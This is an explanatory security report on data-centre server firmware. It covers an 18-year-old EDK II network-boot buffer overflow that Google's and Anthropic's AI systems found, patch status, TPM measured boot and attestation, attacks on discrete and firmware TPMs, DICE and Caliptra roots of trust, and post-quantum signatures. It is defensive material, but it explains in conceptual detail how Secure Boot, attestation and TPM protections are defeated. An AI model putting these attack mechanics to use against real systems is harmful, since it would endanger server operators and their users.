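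While a machine boots over the network, the driver accepts ICMP error messages, which network equipment sends to report problems such as an unreachable address. The driver copies each message into a 504-byte field. In *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, Faisal (2026) attributes the flaw to two errors in the copying code. Once a message exceeds 504 bytes, the code copies the excess instead of the part that fits. After each fragment, it also advances its write position by the total copied so far instead of by that fragment's length. An oversized message therefore overwrites memory beyond the field. Baran adds that nothing earlier in the receiving code limits a message's size.

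The faulty calculation dates from April 2008. Early reports called the flaw 16 years old because they counted from November 2010, when developers carried the code into the IPv6 version, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). Maintainers had revised the code four times since 2008, and neither security audits nor automated testing had found the error. The package that contains it had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023.

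In January 2024 researchers had already disclosed PixieFail, nine flaws in the same package's IPv6 code. Quarkslab's *PixieFail* explains that network boot originally used a few simple protocols that fitted into a network card's firmware, and that support for IPv6 added many more. All of this code handles network input before the operating system and its defences are running.

An attacker can exploit the bug only while the machine is booting over PXE, which takes seconds to a few minutes. The attacker needs no password, only the ability to deliver an ICMP error to the machine's network address. According to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), Red Hat considers servers safe from this attack if they boot from a local disk or are already running.

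Baran writes that the attacker can send the ICMP error from any distance, while Faisal limits the attack to the local network. Both can be right, because ICMP errors can cross routers, but a well-isolated provisioning network would block those from outside. In a data centre with such a network, the most likely attacker is therefore a compromised machine on the same network. Operators who reinstall servers in bulk, or between customers, expose them to the attack again each time.

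Any attacker who can deliver the message can crash the machine and stop it from booting. Running code is harder, because the attacker has to know the exact firmware build. Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, infers that an attack requires some insider knowledge. This requirement may give little protection to an AI data centre with thousands of identical servers, because one correct guess about the build would apply to every machine on the same version.

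Google's team demonstrated the full attack in a laboratory. The attack code repaired the damaged memory to prevent a crash, then altered the firmware's signature checks. The machine booted an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still enabled.

The attack defeats UEFI Secure Boot and every later check that depends on it, including those in the shim and GRUB 2. It doesn't defeat Boot Guard or Platform Secure Boot, but they don't stop it because they verify the firmware in flash at power-on. That firmware is genuine, and the attacker takes over its running copy in memory later.

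Measured boot is also a weak defence here. By the time PXE starts, the firmware has normally recorded its own hash and the Secure Boot settings, all of which are correct. The firmware measures programs when it loads them, but the attacker's code arrives inside a network message and so is not measured. Once running, that code controls the software that sends measurements to the TPM and could supply the expected hashes. If it did not, the record would contain the unsigned operating system's hash, or a gap where the approved boot loader should be.

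**Persistence.** The attacker's code exists only in memory, and the flash chip is unchanged. After a restart, the processor loads and verifies the original firmware again, so the code is gone unless the attacker repeats the attack or has used the first one to store something elsewhere. During a reinstallation, the disk is an obvious place because the attacker's operating system can write to it. Secure Boot should reject an altered boot loader or kernel at the next start, but it does not check ordinary programs and settings, so changes to those could survive. Writing to the flash chip would require getting past its write protection, and Boot Guard or Platform Secure Boot might then refuse to start the machine.

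**Disclosure.** Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a review system based on its Gemini models. An unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in early September by reading the source code. The model also wrote a fix, which Anthropic's researchers checked and sent to the maintainers. TianoCore merged the fix into its public code on 15 October. Disclosure was planned for January 2027, but the flaw became public in October, and TianoCore published its advisory on the 22nd. Manufacturers therefore lost most of the time they had expected to have to prepare updates. According to ThreatRoundup, EDK II's maintainers now argue that keeping a flaw secret does little good when someone else's AI can easily rediscover it.

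**Patches.** The advisory still described the flaw as unpatched when it appeared, even though the correction was already in the public code. By early December ThreatRoundup, relaying The Hacker News, listed the following:

| Supplier | Status |
|---|---|
| EDK II | Fix included in the November 2026 stable release |
| HPE | Fixed firmware for ProLiant Gen10 to Gen12, Synergy, Apollo and Alletra, with builds dated 11 to 13 November |
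| Supermicro | Fixed firmware for individual models; for many older boards, only on request |
| Microsoft's Project Mu (a version of EDK II) | Fixed in release branches on 26 October |
| AMD | Refers customers to the manufacturer of their hardware |
| Debian and Ubuntu | Stable releases unfixed or awaiting evaluation |
| Amazon Linux | AL2 fixed on 30 October; AL2023 not affected |

The Linux packages fix virtual machines, not the firmware of physical servers. The list gives no status for NVIDIA, Dell or Lenovo. NVIDIA's DGX B300 firmware release 26.08.1 came out before the fix existed, if its version number refers to August 2026.

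Anthropic estimates that critical UEFI fixes take 6 to 12 months or more to reach deployed hardware, because they pass through each manufacturer in turn. ThreatRoundup found no reports of attacks in early December, but exploit code had reportedly appeared in three public repositories.

Operators have to find the fixed firmware for every server model, install it and restart the machines. Operators that use attestation also need new reference values. Until an update is available, they can turn off PXE on machines that start from a local disk and isolate the networks that the other machines boot from. ThreatRoundup also recommends filtering oversized ICMP errors on those networks. Blocking all ICMP would interfere with how computers agree on a packet size.

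## How measured boot records and proves what ran

Several of the attacks above would have left a trace in the server's TPM. A TPM has 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs) for measurements. Software can read the registers used during start-up, but it can change them only by extending them, not by writing a value of its choice.

### The extend operation

Extending a register combines its current value with a new measurement:

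PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ digest)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ joins two values end to end, and the digest is the hash of whatever the firmware is measuring. The firmware computes the digest, then the TPM computes the outer hash and replaces the old value with the result. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that maintains the TPM standard, sets the usual rules for UEFI machines in its *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023). Under those rules, PCRs 0 to 15 return to their starting value, normally all zeros, only when the whole host resets.

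An Arch Linux forum user, Snowflake2 (2025), in *Unknown bzImage hash creates digest extending PCR 4 in TPM 2 eventlog*, posted the measurements from one machine's start-up. Three of the entries for PCR 4 are a separator (a fixed marker between phases of the boot), a boot loader and an image containing the Linux kernel. If they were the only entries, the register would go through these values:

- P0 = 0000…
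- P1 = H(P0 ‖ df3f6198…), after the separator
- P2 = H(P1 ‖ 1c708c78…), after the boot loader
- P3 = H(P2 ‖ d36d6b46…), after the kernel image

The TPM keeps only P3. To see what happens when an event changes, suppose the three digests are 42, 17 and 63, and H is the remainder when the joined four-digit number is divided by 97. The second step joins 42 and 17 into 4217, which leaves a remainder of 46.

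| Events in order | After the first | After the second | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator 42, boot loader 17, kernel 63 | 42 | 46 | 07 |
| Separator 42, altered boot loader 18, kernel 63 | 42 | 47 | 10 |
| Separator 42, kernel 63, boot loader 17 | 42 | 92 | 02 |

Changing one event or swapping two gives a different final value. But the toy rule would be useless in a real TPM, because an attacker could choose a later measurement that brings the register back to the approved value. After the altered boot loader the register holds 47, and recording 60 instead of 63 brings it to the approved value, 07. With SHA-256, the attacker would need a digest x such that H(P_bad ‖ x) equals the approved value. Nobody knows a practical way to find one, and guessing would take around 2^256 attempts.

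A TPM can keep a separate set of registers, called a bank, for each hash function it supports. The Trusted Computing Group's rules require firmware to extend every active bank, but some firmware does not. *Measured Boot Pitfall PCR Bank Misconfiguration* (raymo200915, 2025) describes a machine whose earliest boot stage recorded SHA-256 but not SHA-1 hashes, while the next stage recorded both, so the SHA-1 registers lacked the first measurements. If firmware leaves a bank completely empty, later software can fill it with the hashes of a healthy boot, so a verifier should ask only for a bank that every stage extends.

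### The event log

A PCR's final value does not reveal which events produced it, so firmware also keeps an event log, a list in ordinary memory that gives each measurement's register, type, digest and description. The verifier starts from the register's initial value, applies the extend operation to each digest in turn and compares the result with the value from the TPM. An attacker can edit the log, but if a digest is missing, altered or out of order within its register, the recomputed value will not match.

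This replay confirms the digests in the log but not all the data recorded beside them, so Intel's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) event logs* (2024) goes slightly too far in advising that a verifier can trust the individual entries once it succeeds. The digest for a Secure Boot variable is a hash of data that the log also contains, so the verifier can check one against the other. The digest for a boot program is a hash of the program itself, so an attacker could change the file path recorded beside it without affecting the replay.

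A log can also be correct but incomplete. In *TPMSpy*, Lacko and Švenda (2026) tested this by placing a recorder between virtual machines and their software TPMs and comparing the captured commands with the logs. They examined 14 versions of systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux servers, and booted each NixOS system version 1,000 times. The firmware's log matched the commands it was meant to describe, but Linux kept some later measurements in separate files. These included some of systemd's own measurements in PCRs 11 and 15, and the hashes of individual files that Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture adds to PCR 10, which can number in the hundreds. A verifier that requests only the firmware's log cannot recompute those registers.

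Lacko and Švenda also found a measurement by systemd's boot loader that developers added in 2016 but did not document until 2021. Their method would not find a program that nobody measured, because such a program produces no TPM command to capture. Replaying a log would also miss such a program.

### What PCRs 0 to 7 hold

The Trusted Computing Group reserves the first eight registers for firmware. The last column below shows what they contained on one Dell server, according to NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation* (2026).

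| PCR | Conventional contents | Example from a Dell server |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Motherboard firmware and its built-in drivers | Firmware version and several firmware images |
| 1 | Firmware configuration | Boot order, boot entries, table of devices |
| 2 | Other UEFI drivers and applications, including those on add-in cards | 29 drivers |
| 3 | Configuration and data for the code in PCR 2 | Separator only |
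| 4 | Boot manager code and boot attempts | A Dell utility and the image that the server booted |
| 5 | Boot manager configuration and the disk's partition table | Separator and the hand-over to the operating system |
| 6 | Whatever the manufacturer chooses | Separator only |
| 7 | Secure Boot policy | The Secure Boot setting and the PK, KEK, db and dbx |

Because PCRs 0 and 2 are separate, an owner can add or replace a network card without changing the measurement of the motherboard's firmware. The separator marks where the firmware stops measuring. Under the specification, firmware that fails to take a required measurement must extend an error value into all eight registers, so that none of them can match a healthy boot.

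On the Dell server, PCR 7 recorded that Secure Boot was off. A verifier that took its reference value from this machine would accept servers with Secure Boot off and raise an alarm when somebody turned it on.

PCRs 8 to 15 belong to the operating system. In Lacko and Švenda's tests of Fedora, for example, GRUB extended PCR 8 and the shim extended PCR 14. Not all firmware makers follow the convention. According to the documentation for Dasharo, a firmware distribution based on the open-source project coreboot, coreboot measures its own stages into PCR 2, where most verifiers would look for measurements of add-in cards.

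A verifier needs reference values to compare these values with. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025) lists reference values for PCRs 0 and 7 but none for PCRs 1 to 6. The list applies to the processor module in a switch tray, the part of a rack that connects its GPUs to one another. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* identifies the product as the GB200 NVL switch system. The list does not cover the host processors of the rack's GPU servers, or a machine such as the DGX B300.

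NVIDIA omits some PCRs because it publishes only values that stay the same across individual machines and configurations, according to its *TPM Reference Measurements*. PCRs 1 and 5 vary because they contain boot entries and partition tables. The omission of PCR 4 is harder to understand, because it contains the shim, GRUB and the kernel, according to NVIDIA's *TPM*, a manual page for InfiniBand switches. These should be identical on every switch with the same software release. But PCR 4 also records boot attempts, so a switch that first tried another boot device would end with a different value, which may be why NVIDIA leaves it out.

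A match on PCRs 0 and 7 therefore confirms the switch's firmware and Secure Boot policy, but does not identify its kernel. An older, vulnerable kernel signed under the same certificate could leave both values unchanged. To detect such a kernel, an operator has to collect reference values for PCR 4 or examine the log.

### From registers to a signed quote

A verifier requests a quote rather than relying on what the host's software reports. A quote is a statement of PCR values that the TPM signs with an attestation key, whose private half never leaves the TPM.

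The verifier first needs proof that the key really is in a TPM and not in a file on an attacker's disk. Every TPM also has an endorsement key, for which the TPM's manufacturer issues a certificate. In the arrangement that NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes, as in most others, the endorsement key can only decrypt, so it cannot sign for the attestation key. A challenge binds the two keys instead:

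1. The server sends the endorsement key's certificate and the public half of the attestation key.
2. The verifier checks the certificate against the TPM manufacturer's root certificate.
3. The verifier encrypts a random secret for the endorsement key. It includes a hash of the attestation key's public description, which states among other things that the private half cannot leave the TPM.
4. The TPM decrypts the package, and releases the secret only if it holds an attestation key with that hash.
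5. The server returns the secret, and the verifier accepts the attestation key as belonging to that TPM. In a larger system, a certificate authority may run the challenge and issue a certificate for the attestation key.

After that, each quote is a shorter exchange. The verifier sends a nonce (a random number it has not used before) and a list of PCRs. The TPM hashes the values of those PCRs together and signs the hash, the list and the nonce with the attestation key. The server returns this signed statement with the PCR values and the event log. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, confirms that the PCR values produce the signed hash, replays the log and applies its policy to the entries.

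The nonce stops an attacker from saving a quote while a server is healthy and presenting it after a compromise. It does not show which physical machine the quote came from, so an attacker might still relay a fresh quote from another, healthy server.

NVIDIA links the key to the device in the factory for its switch trays. It issues a certificate for an initial attestation key, through a chain that runs from NVIDIA's own root to the facility that provisioned the switch. A verifier can rely on NVIDIA's root certificate instead of running the challenge, but it has to trust NVIDIA's provisioning process. An administrator requests the quote through the switch's operating system. The BMC cannot supply the quote, but it collects evidence about other chips in the tray over a different protocol, SPDM.

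A TPM can also act on the registers without an outside verifier. It can seal a secret, which means encrypting it and releasing it only while chosen PCRs have particular values. BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption, seals its key to PCRs 7 and 11 by default, and Linux servers can use the same technique to unlock their disks unattended.

### When legitimate changes alter the measurements

A firmware update normally changes PCR 0, and a new boot loader or kernel changes PCR 4. According to Dasharo, opening the firmware's setup menu also adds a measurement, even if the user changes nothing, because the menu is a program. Disabling one device can alter a recorded setting, remove the measurement of the device's option ROM and change the boot entries. The first boot after installing Dasharo's firmware produces a different log from the second, because the firmware is still initialising its variables.

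One way to handle this is to calculate the new values before an update. For PCR 4, this requires knowing exactly what the firmware will hash. The hashing rule for UEFI programs skips parts of the file, such as the signature. Using this rule, Snowflake2 could reproduce the digests of the boot loader and the combined kernel image, but not the digest of the kernel inside that image.

In February 2026 another forum user solved a similar problem on a virtual machine. The virtual machine software had changed 12 bytes in the kernel's header while loading it, to fill in details such as the addresses of the command line and the initial file system. Once the user made the same changes to the file, the calculated digest matched the log. An operator with a few standard server models and control over the boot image can feasibly predict digests, but somebody has to investigate each mismatch like this.

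Intel recommends evaluating the log instead. A policy can require that the log replays correctly and that the Secure Boot entry is "enabled", without fixing the value of PCR 7. An update to dbx then changes the register but does not cause the check to fail. When a check does fail, the log also shows which event differed. However, a server with the leaked PKfail test key would pass a policy that covers only the Secure Boot entry.

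Sealed secrets need another approach, because the TPM compares only register values and does not read the log. The owner can seal a disk key to a public key instead of a fixed PCR value. The TPM then releases the disk key when the current value has a valid signature from the matching private key. A software supplier can therefore sign the expected value for each new kernel and ship the signature with the update. systemd uses such signed policies with PCR 11, which covers the parts of a combined kernel image.

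Operators can also copy the values from machines they believe are healthy, as NVIDIA's server management software does. NVIDIA warns that the values can change often, and suggests studying past reports to find registers stable enough to enforce. Enforcing only those registers reduces false alarms, but the ones an operator drops may be the ones an attacker would change.

### The first measurement

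Measured boot depends on an accurate first measurement. Under the Trusted Computing Group's rules, the first code to run may measure itself. If an attacker has replaced that code in flash, the replacement can send the TPM the hash of the original, then do the same for every later stage. Replaying the log will then produce the same values that the TPM signs.

The remedy is to have the processor take or check the first measurement. When Intel Boot Guard measures the initial boot block, the processor extends PCR 0 before any of the manufacturer's code runs. In *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log*, the developer mjg59 recorded the traffic to a TPM and found two Boot Guard measurements, one for PCR 0 and one for PCR 7, that appeared to come from the processor rather than the firmware.

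No event log exists at that moment, so the firmware has to add the entries afterwards. The processor also starts the TPM in a mode that gives PCR 0 a different initial value. Dasharo notes that older versions of two common tools, tpm2_eventlog and fwupd, did not allow for this and calculated the wrong result. A failed replay therefore does not always indicate tampering.

A related weakness is that if the first code to run cannot start the TPM, later software might start it and record a false history from the beginning. In this situation, the specification calls for firmware to cut off access to the TPM, or to restart or disable the machine.

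### Attacks on discrete TPMs

A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard, connected to the processor by a few exposed wires. Someone with about $10 of equipment can probe those wires and read a disk key as the TPM sends it, unless the software encrypts the exchange.

Encryption does not stop an attacker from restarting the TPM while the host keeps running. The restart returns the TPM's registers to zero, and whoever controls the host can then extend them with the measurements of an approved boot. Bernhard Kauer discovered this attack in 2004, and Werling, Zahin and Seifert reproduced it on current TPM 2.0 chips in *Not Discrete Enough* (2025). The attacker needs brief access to the motherboard and the ability to boot their own operating system. On a Lenovo laptop and a desktop with an ASRock board, the researchers obtained the BitLocker key and decrypted the disk in under ten minutes.

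The experiment concerned disk encryption, but Kauer had already pointed out that the same flaw breaks remote attestation. The TPM would sign the forged values with its genuine attestation key. Encrypting the connection does not help, because the attacker's operating system opens the encrypted session.

In a locked data centre the attacker would have to be a technician, an intruder or someone who handles the server before delivery. But some variants don't need physical access. Werling and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which other researchers reset a discrete TPM through software alone, which a bare-metal tenant might also be able to do.

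Some motherboards prevent a separate reset by linking the TPM's reset to the host's. The researchers recommend requiring a PIN on existing machines and putting the TPM inside the main processor or chipset in new ones. A PIN suits a laptop better than a server that has to restart with nobody present. It protects a sealed disk key but doesn't make a quote harder to forge.

### Attacks on firmware TPMs

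A firmware TPM runs on a protected part of the main processor, so it has no external wires to probe. On AMD and Intel machines, it stores its permanent data in the flash chip that also contains the UEFI firmware. The processor encrypts this data with keys unique to that processor.

In *faulTPM* (2023), Jacob, Werling and colleagues extracted those keys from AMD processors. They disturbed the supply voltage at a precise moment to make AMD's security processor malfunction, recovered a secret specific to the chip and used it to decrypt the TPM's entire stored state. TechSpot's *Researchers fully compromise AMD fTPM, confirming voltage fault injection vulnerability* reports that the attack took hours of physical access and worked on the Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations. The attack is more damaging than a reset because the attacker gets the TPM's private keys. With a stolen attestation key, they could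 sign false quotes later without touching the server again.

A newer attack, described in *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026), leaves the encryption intact. The researchers saved a copy of the encrypted data and restored it later, which also returned the TPM's count of failed PIN attempts to its earlier value. Many newer flash chips contain counters that can only increase, so that the processor can detect an old copy. But the researchers extracted the key that protects these counters from Winbond flash chips by disturbing the chips' voltage, and AMD's processors did not check that a counter had increased. Two AMD desktops whose flash chips had no such counters simply accepted the old copy.

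Without the attempt limit, the researchers' equipment could try every four-digit Windows Hello PIN in 40 hours instead of 69 days. Finding a six-digit BitLocker PIN would take at most 20 days instead of 19 years. The researchers ran the end-to-end tests on laptops, and the attack requires hardware attached to the flash chip. The attack does not forge PCR values or reveal the attestation key, so its effect on a server's quotes is limited. However, it weakens the PIN that the same Berlin group had proposed as a defence for discrete TPMs.

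None of the companies the researchers notified has committed to fixing the underlying flaws. Microsoft has raised its recommended minimum length for Windows Hello PINs to six digits. A long passphrase would be safer, because its security does not depend on the attempt limit.

### The 2026 flaws in the TPM reference code

Two flaws published on 11 August 2026 matter more for rented servers, because an attacker needs administrator rights but not physical access to exploit them. Both are in the reference code that the Trusted Computing Group provides to companies building TPMs, and both threaten the link between the endorsement key and the attestation key.

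The first, CVE-2026-6726, has a severity of 7.9 out of 10, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6726* (2026) attributes it to an incorrect conversion between data types. An attacker can use it to trick a certificate authority into certifying a false attestation key. The Trusted Computing Group warns in its advisory that the attacker can then fake PCR quotes. The signature and certificate would pass the verifier's checks, and the log could describe any boot the attacker chose.

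The second, CVE-2026-6727, is a timing leak. The time the TPM takes to decrypt a message depends slightly on the contents, and an attacker who measures it can recover secrets encrypted for the endorsement key. The challenge described above relies on such a secret. The flaw affects every revision of the reference code up to version 184, from 2025, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026). CERT/CC adds that the flaw may allow forged attestations under certain conditions.

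Whether a TPM is vulnerable depends on how much of the reference code its maker used. Operators need updated TPM firmware from the manufacturer, and verifiers need to know which servers have it. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) describes endorsement keys tied to a firmware version, with the version written in the certificate. A verifier can then refuse TPMs with known flaws. If a TPM doesn't support such keys, the verifier has to take additional steps to establish the version.

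An attacker could also forge a quote by breaking its signature algorithm. Common TPM keys use RSA or elliptic curves, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. Version 1.07 of the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification* adds algorithms designed to resist quantum attacks. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *New Guidance Helps Businesses Verify Quantum-Safe Hardware Claims* reports that not all TPMs on sale offer these algorithms and that some products advertised as compliant lack full protection.

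## Roots of trust built into chips

A TPM stores and signs measurements, but another component has to take the first one. On the host, an Intel or AMD processor can do this. The BMC, the GPUs and the network cards need their own roots of trust. Designers put these either in a separate chip on the circuit board or inside the chip they protect.

### External and internal roots of trust

An external root of trust is a small security chip that guards the flash memory from which another chip boots. Google described one, Titan, in 2017. When a server receives power, Titan checks its own firmware while holding the main processor in reset. It then reads the boot firmware from flash, verifies the signature and lets the processor start. Microsoft's Cerberus occupies a similar position, but it also filters traffic to the flash while the server is running, so it can block unauthorised writes. On NVIDIA's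 DGX B300, external roots of trust check the firmware of the BMC and the host.

An external chip can protect a processor that has no secure boot of its own. Because it controls access to the flash, it can also restore a backup when the firmware is damaged. However, its wiring is exposed, so someone with access to the board can insert a device that shows approved firmware to the security chip and different firmware to the processor. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for an open-source root of trust, describes this attack as feasible for anyone with reasonable skill. The external chip may also be unable to tell whether someone has unlocked the processor's debug port.

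An internal root of trust, such as AMD's Platform Security Processor, is part of the processor or network chip itself. It checks firmware on the same silicon that will run it, so there are no exposed wires between the check and the execution. It can also include the debug settings in its measurements. But it protects only its own chip, and if the firmware in flash is damaged, it needs another source for a good copy. The faulTPM paper also showed that an attacker can defeat an internal design by disturbing its supply voltage.

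A server can use both a built-in root of trust and an external one, with the external chip handling recovery. CHIPS Alliance argues that this division does not weaken security, because an attacker with physical access can easily block recovery wherever the designers put it. Neither kind of root of trust would stop CVE-2026-97631, nor would Boot Guard.

### How DICE derives keys from firmware

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a method that the Trusted Computing Group standardised, gives a device keys that depend on the firmware it runs. It starts from a random secret, unique to each chip. At every boot, each stage computes a secret for the next one:

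S_next = F(S_current, H(next code))

F is a one-way function, usually a keyed hash called HMAC, that mixes a secret with other data. Each stage passes the new secret to the next stage, then erases or locks its own secret before the next stage runs.

Consider a chip with three layers: start-up code in read-only memory (ROM), a loader and the runtime firmware.

- S0 = the device secret
- S1 = F(S0, H(loader))
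- S2 = F(S1, H(runtime firmware))

In this example, F is the toy rule from the previous section, which joins two numbers, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder. The approved loader has the hash 62 and the approved runtime firmware has the hash 28.

| Device and firmware | S0 | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved firmware | 35 | 70 | 44 |
| Altered runtime firmware, hash 29 | 35 | 70 | 45 |
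| Altered loader, hash 63 | 35 | 71 | 47 |
| Another device with the approved firmware | 36 | 73 | 53 |

An altered loader changes S2 even though the runtime firmware is the same. Under the toy rule, anyone who knew S1 could calculate S0 from it, but a real one-way function prevents this.

Each layer then uses a fixed procedure to turn its secret into a key pair, K0, K1 or K2. The certificates link the pairs together:

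1. In the factory, the manufacturer signs a certificate for the public half of K0.
2. At boot, the ROM signs a certificate for K1 with K0. The certificate includes the loader's hash, 62.
3. The loader signs a certificate for K2 with K1. This one includes the runtime firmware's hash, 28.
4. The runtime firmware signs the verifier's nonce with K2.

The verifier checks the signatures, starting from the manufacturer's root certificate, and compares 62 and 28 with its reference values. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 cards also identify themselves with a layered certificate chain.

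Suppose an attacker installs runtime firmware with the hash 29. The loader issues a certificate containing 29, and the verifier rejects it. The attacker could present an old certificate containing 28, but would need the private key derived from 44, and the altered firmware receives only 45. If the attacker replaces the loader instead, the new loader can write any hash into the runtime firmware's certificate, but this doesn't help because the ROM has already certified the loader with the hash 63.

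A flaw in the approved loader is more serious, because an attacker who exploits it might read S1 and issue certificates for any runtime firmware. Once the manufacturer corrects the loader, its hash changes, and the device derives a new S1 that the attacker cannot compute. The verifier also has to stop accepting the old loader's hash. But if S0 leaks, a firmware update cannot repair the damage, because the attacker can compute every later secret.

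Legitimate firmware updates also change the keys, so an operator who has encrypted data for a key derived from the old firmware has to re-encrypt it for a new key before the update.

### Caliptra's boot flow

Caliptra is a root of trust that chip makers can build into their processors, GPUs and network chips. It began in the Open Compute Project. CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, now maintains the code. The hardware design and firmware are public, and CHIPS Alliance intends manufacturers to use them unmodified.

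In the simpler of its two configurations, passive mode, Caliptra collects measurements while the surrounding chip controls its own boot:

1. Power-on starts Caliptra's ROM and the surrounding chip's ROM.
2. The chip's ROM waits for a ready signal from Caliptra, then fetches the first piece of firmware.
3. If this is Caliptra's own firmware, the chip's ROM hands it over. Caliptra's ROM verifies the signature, measures the firmware and starts it.
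4. If it is the chip's firmware, the chip's ROM hashes it and submits the hash to Caliptra before running it.
5. Each later stage verifies and hashes the next one, and submits the hash before handing over control.
6. Caliptra's firmware uses the submitted hashes to produce signed attestations.

Caliptra's ROM can hold only eight measurements before Caliptra's firmware starts. If the surrounding chip exceeds that limit, it has to disable attestation until the next cold reset, because any report would be incomplete.

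Passive mode therefore depends on the surrounding chip to submit accurate hashes. The specification's threat table includes a chip that sends manipulated measurements but lists no countermeasure. An attacker who only replaces firmware in flash should still fail, because the chip's unchangeable ROM hashes the replacement first. To hide the replacement, the attacker would need a flaw in that ROM or in a later stage that has already passed its check.

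In subsystem mode, Caliptra also controls which firmware the chip may run. It works with a second controller that runs manufacturer-specific firmware. A component such as the BMC streams Caliptra's firmware, a manifest for the chip's other firmware and the second controller's firmware into the chip, in that order, and Caliptra authenticates each one. The second controller then fetches the remaining firmware and submits each piece to Caliptra for authorisation. A compromised BMC could withhold the firmware and stop the chip from starting, but it should not be able to substitute unsigned code.

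### Caliptra's keys and certificates

Caliptra's device secret comes from an encrypted value in the chip's fuses. At a cold boot, Caliptra's hardware decrypts the value, uses it to derive the first key and immediately clears it. The derived secrets go into a hardware key vault, where firmware can use the keys but cannot read them. A firmware flaw might therefore let an attacker request false signatures, but shouldn't let them copy the key and sign elsewhere.

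For these secrets, the designers assume that the attacker controls all changeable firmware on the chip, including Caliptra's own. They also consider attacks that use voltage, electromagnetic radiation or extreme temperatures, including by pouring liquid nitrogen over the package. They exclude attacks that require opening the package.

Caliptra's certificate chain has an owner layer between the factory identity and the loader. The factory certificate is permanent, so a copied device secret would remain useful for the life of the chip. To guard against this, the owner can burn up to two 16-byte random values into fuses, which Caliptra mixes into a new identity that someone with only the old secret cannot derive.

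The owner has to register this identity over a connection that an attacker cannot intercept. Otherwise, someone who already has the device secret could use the factory identity to vouch for a false replacement. The two slots are also permanent, so a second-hand buyer may find both already used.

The loader's certificate records the loader's hash, whether debugging is unlocked, the firmware's security version and the hash of the owner's public key. The debug state is also an input to the loader's secret, so unlocking the debug port changes every key from that layer down. Caliptra's firmware carries the owner's signature as well as the vendor's, which helps a manufacturer transfer control to an operator.

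### Version 2.1, the 2023 audit and adoption

CHIPS Alliance released Caliptra 2.1 in October 2025. Its announcement describes a security subsystem that supports ownership transfer and streaming boot for recovery (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). The release also includes two post-quantum algorithms, ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for establishing encryption keys, with protection against attackers who try to infer keys from power use or similar signals. Under the 2.1 specification, each certificate carries both an elliptic-curve signature and an ML-DSA signature.

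Another addition, L.O.C.K., manages the keys of self-encrypting drives. Microsoft developed it with Google and the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. It also lets a drive produce signed evidence that it has erased its data securely, which could be useful when a server changes hands.

In August and September 2023, Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to assess Caliptra version 0.9. The testers examined whether an attacker could bypass firmware authentication or silently drop measurements, and whether signing operations leaked information about the device secret. They also checked that a chip in debug mode could not present certificates leading back to the manufacturer's. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), they found 26 vulnerabilities, which Caliptra's developers fixed before publication.

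The assessment covered the ROM, the loader and the runtime firmware, so it gives no assurance about the post-quantum hardware or the subsystem that came later. It also cannot show that a manufacturer connected Caliptra correctly inside a particular chip. A buyer needs an audit of the Caliptra version in the product and of how the manufacturer integrated it.

The release announcement names Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and AMD as partners but lists no products that contain Caliptra. A company's role in the project is not evidence that its current GPUs or network cards use the design. Operators have to ask the supplier whether each chip contains Caliptra and, if so, which version.

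### Why a signature algorithm in ROM is hard to replace

The code that checks the first firmware signature is in the chip's ROM, which is fixed at manufacture, and it supports only particular signature algorithms. If a signing key leaks, the manufacturer may be able to switch to another key whose hash is already in the chip's fuses, but a break in the algorithm would compromise every key that uses it.

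A firmware update can add a new signature algorithm to the later boot stages, but it cannot change the ROM. An attacker who can forge the old type of signature can still make the ROM accept malicious firmware, which then runs before the updated checks. NSA (2026) warned on 2 December that buying devices without quantum-resistant protection could therefore lead to costly hardware replacement.

Designers can prepare by putting a second algorithm in the ROM and adding a fuse that makes it mandatory. Caliptra has such a fuse for LMS, a post-quantum signature scheme, and one of the hashes in the loader's certificate covers the fuse setting.

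The second algorithm protects a device only if the device no longer accepts the first by itself. Stern (2026) makes a similar point about networks in *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*. Each computer that moves to quantum-resistant encryption protects more of the traffic, but an attacker can impersonate any vulnerable identity that the network still accepts. A verifier in a large data centre would have the same problem if it still accepted old certificates from a few servers.

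### Post-quantum signatures for firmware

Most firmware signatures use RSA or elliptic curves, as common TPM keys do, so an attacker with a large enough quantum computer could sign malicious firmware for every device that accepts the manufacturer's key. This affects purchasing decisions today because the hardware may still be in use when such a computer exists. NSA (2026) calls this threat "trust now, exploit later".

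NSA's approved set of algorithms for US national security systems, CNSA 2.0, gives manufacturers two main routes:

| Algorithm | Mathematical basis | Main drawback | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS or XMSS | Hash functions | Each key can sign a limited number of files, and the signer has to track its use | Firmware with few releases and a root that is hard to change |
| ML-DSA-87 | Structured lattices | Signatures of 4,627 bytes, against 96 for a common elliptic-curve scheme | Large volumes of software from many signers |

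The NSA considers LMS and XMSS a good fit for systems with tightly controlled upgrades, where a change can take a decade. For LMS, Stern recommends a version with 192-bit hashes.

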